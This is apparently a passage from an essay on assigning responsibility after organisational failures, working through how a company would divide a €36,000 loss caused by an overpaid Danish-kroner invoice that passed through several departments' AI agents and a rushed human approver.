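Thompson also criticises the 9/11 Commission for deliberately avoiding individual blame. The commission wrote that "information was not shared", without identifying who failed to share it or whose job needs to change. He thinks investigators need to know who did what even if nobody deserves punishment. He recommends appointing named people to monitor how an organisation works and correct defects in its structure. If they neglect that duty, it will be clear whom to hold responsible next time.

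A blame-free review should still name the people involved. Reviewers can establish that a particular developer left out the currency field, and ask what that developer knew about foreign suppliers, without starting disciplinary proceedings. The company can reserve sanctions for people who conceal errors, deliberately bypass controls or ignore warnings they understood. It should tell staff this in advance, because they won't report errors if they have to guess whether they will be punished.

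### A worked allocation for the kroner payment

Suppose the message format did have a currency field, but it was optional, and the review finds the following:

- Procurement's agent left the field blank. Its owner had instructions to test it on foreign invoices but had used only euro invoices.
- Accounts payable had a written rule to hold any invoice without a currency. The owner of its agent had never added the rule to the agent's instructions.
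- Nobody had asked treasury to compare payments with purchase orders, and its agent had no access to them.
- The manager had ten minutes to approve 60 payments and also couldn't see the purchase orders.

The supplier returns €129,300 and keeps €30,000 that it spent on materials in good faith. Recovering the money costs another €6,000, so the company's final loss is €36,000. The business units should divide this amount rather than the original €159,300.

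| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the error? | Procurement, accounts payable and treasury (including the manager), with a third each | Correcting any one of the three failures would have prevented it |
| Who failed a duty? | The owners of the procurement and accounts-payable agents | Each had a clear instruction that they could have followed |
| Who must answer for it? | The owner of the whole payment process | This person should have arranged a comparison with the purchase order |
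| Whose budget pays? | Procurement €12,000, accounts payable €12,000 and the central budget €12,000 | Treasury failed no duty, so its share moves to the central budget |

If the company never appointed a process owner, the finance chief should answer for letting the chain of agents handle payments without one. The manager had no realistic way to catch the error, so disciplining them would create a moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure that they had little control over.

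The company charges the two units equally on the assumption that their agents' owners were about equally careless. If the accounts-payable owner had seen earlier wrong guesses and ignored them, the company could charge accounts payable twice as much as procurement (€16,000 and €8,000), and the owner might also face disciplinary action. If accounts payable had instead discovered and reported the overpayment itself, the company could halve the unit's €12,000 charge and take the other €6,000 from the central budget.

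The central budget should also pay to make the currency field compulsory. Otherwise, another Danish invoice might arrive before the departments settle the cost of the repair.
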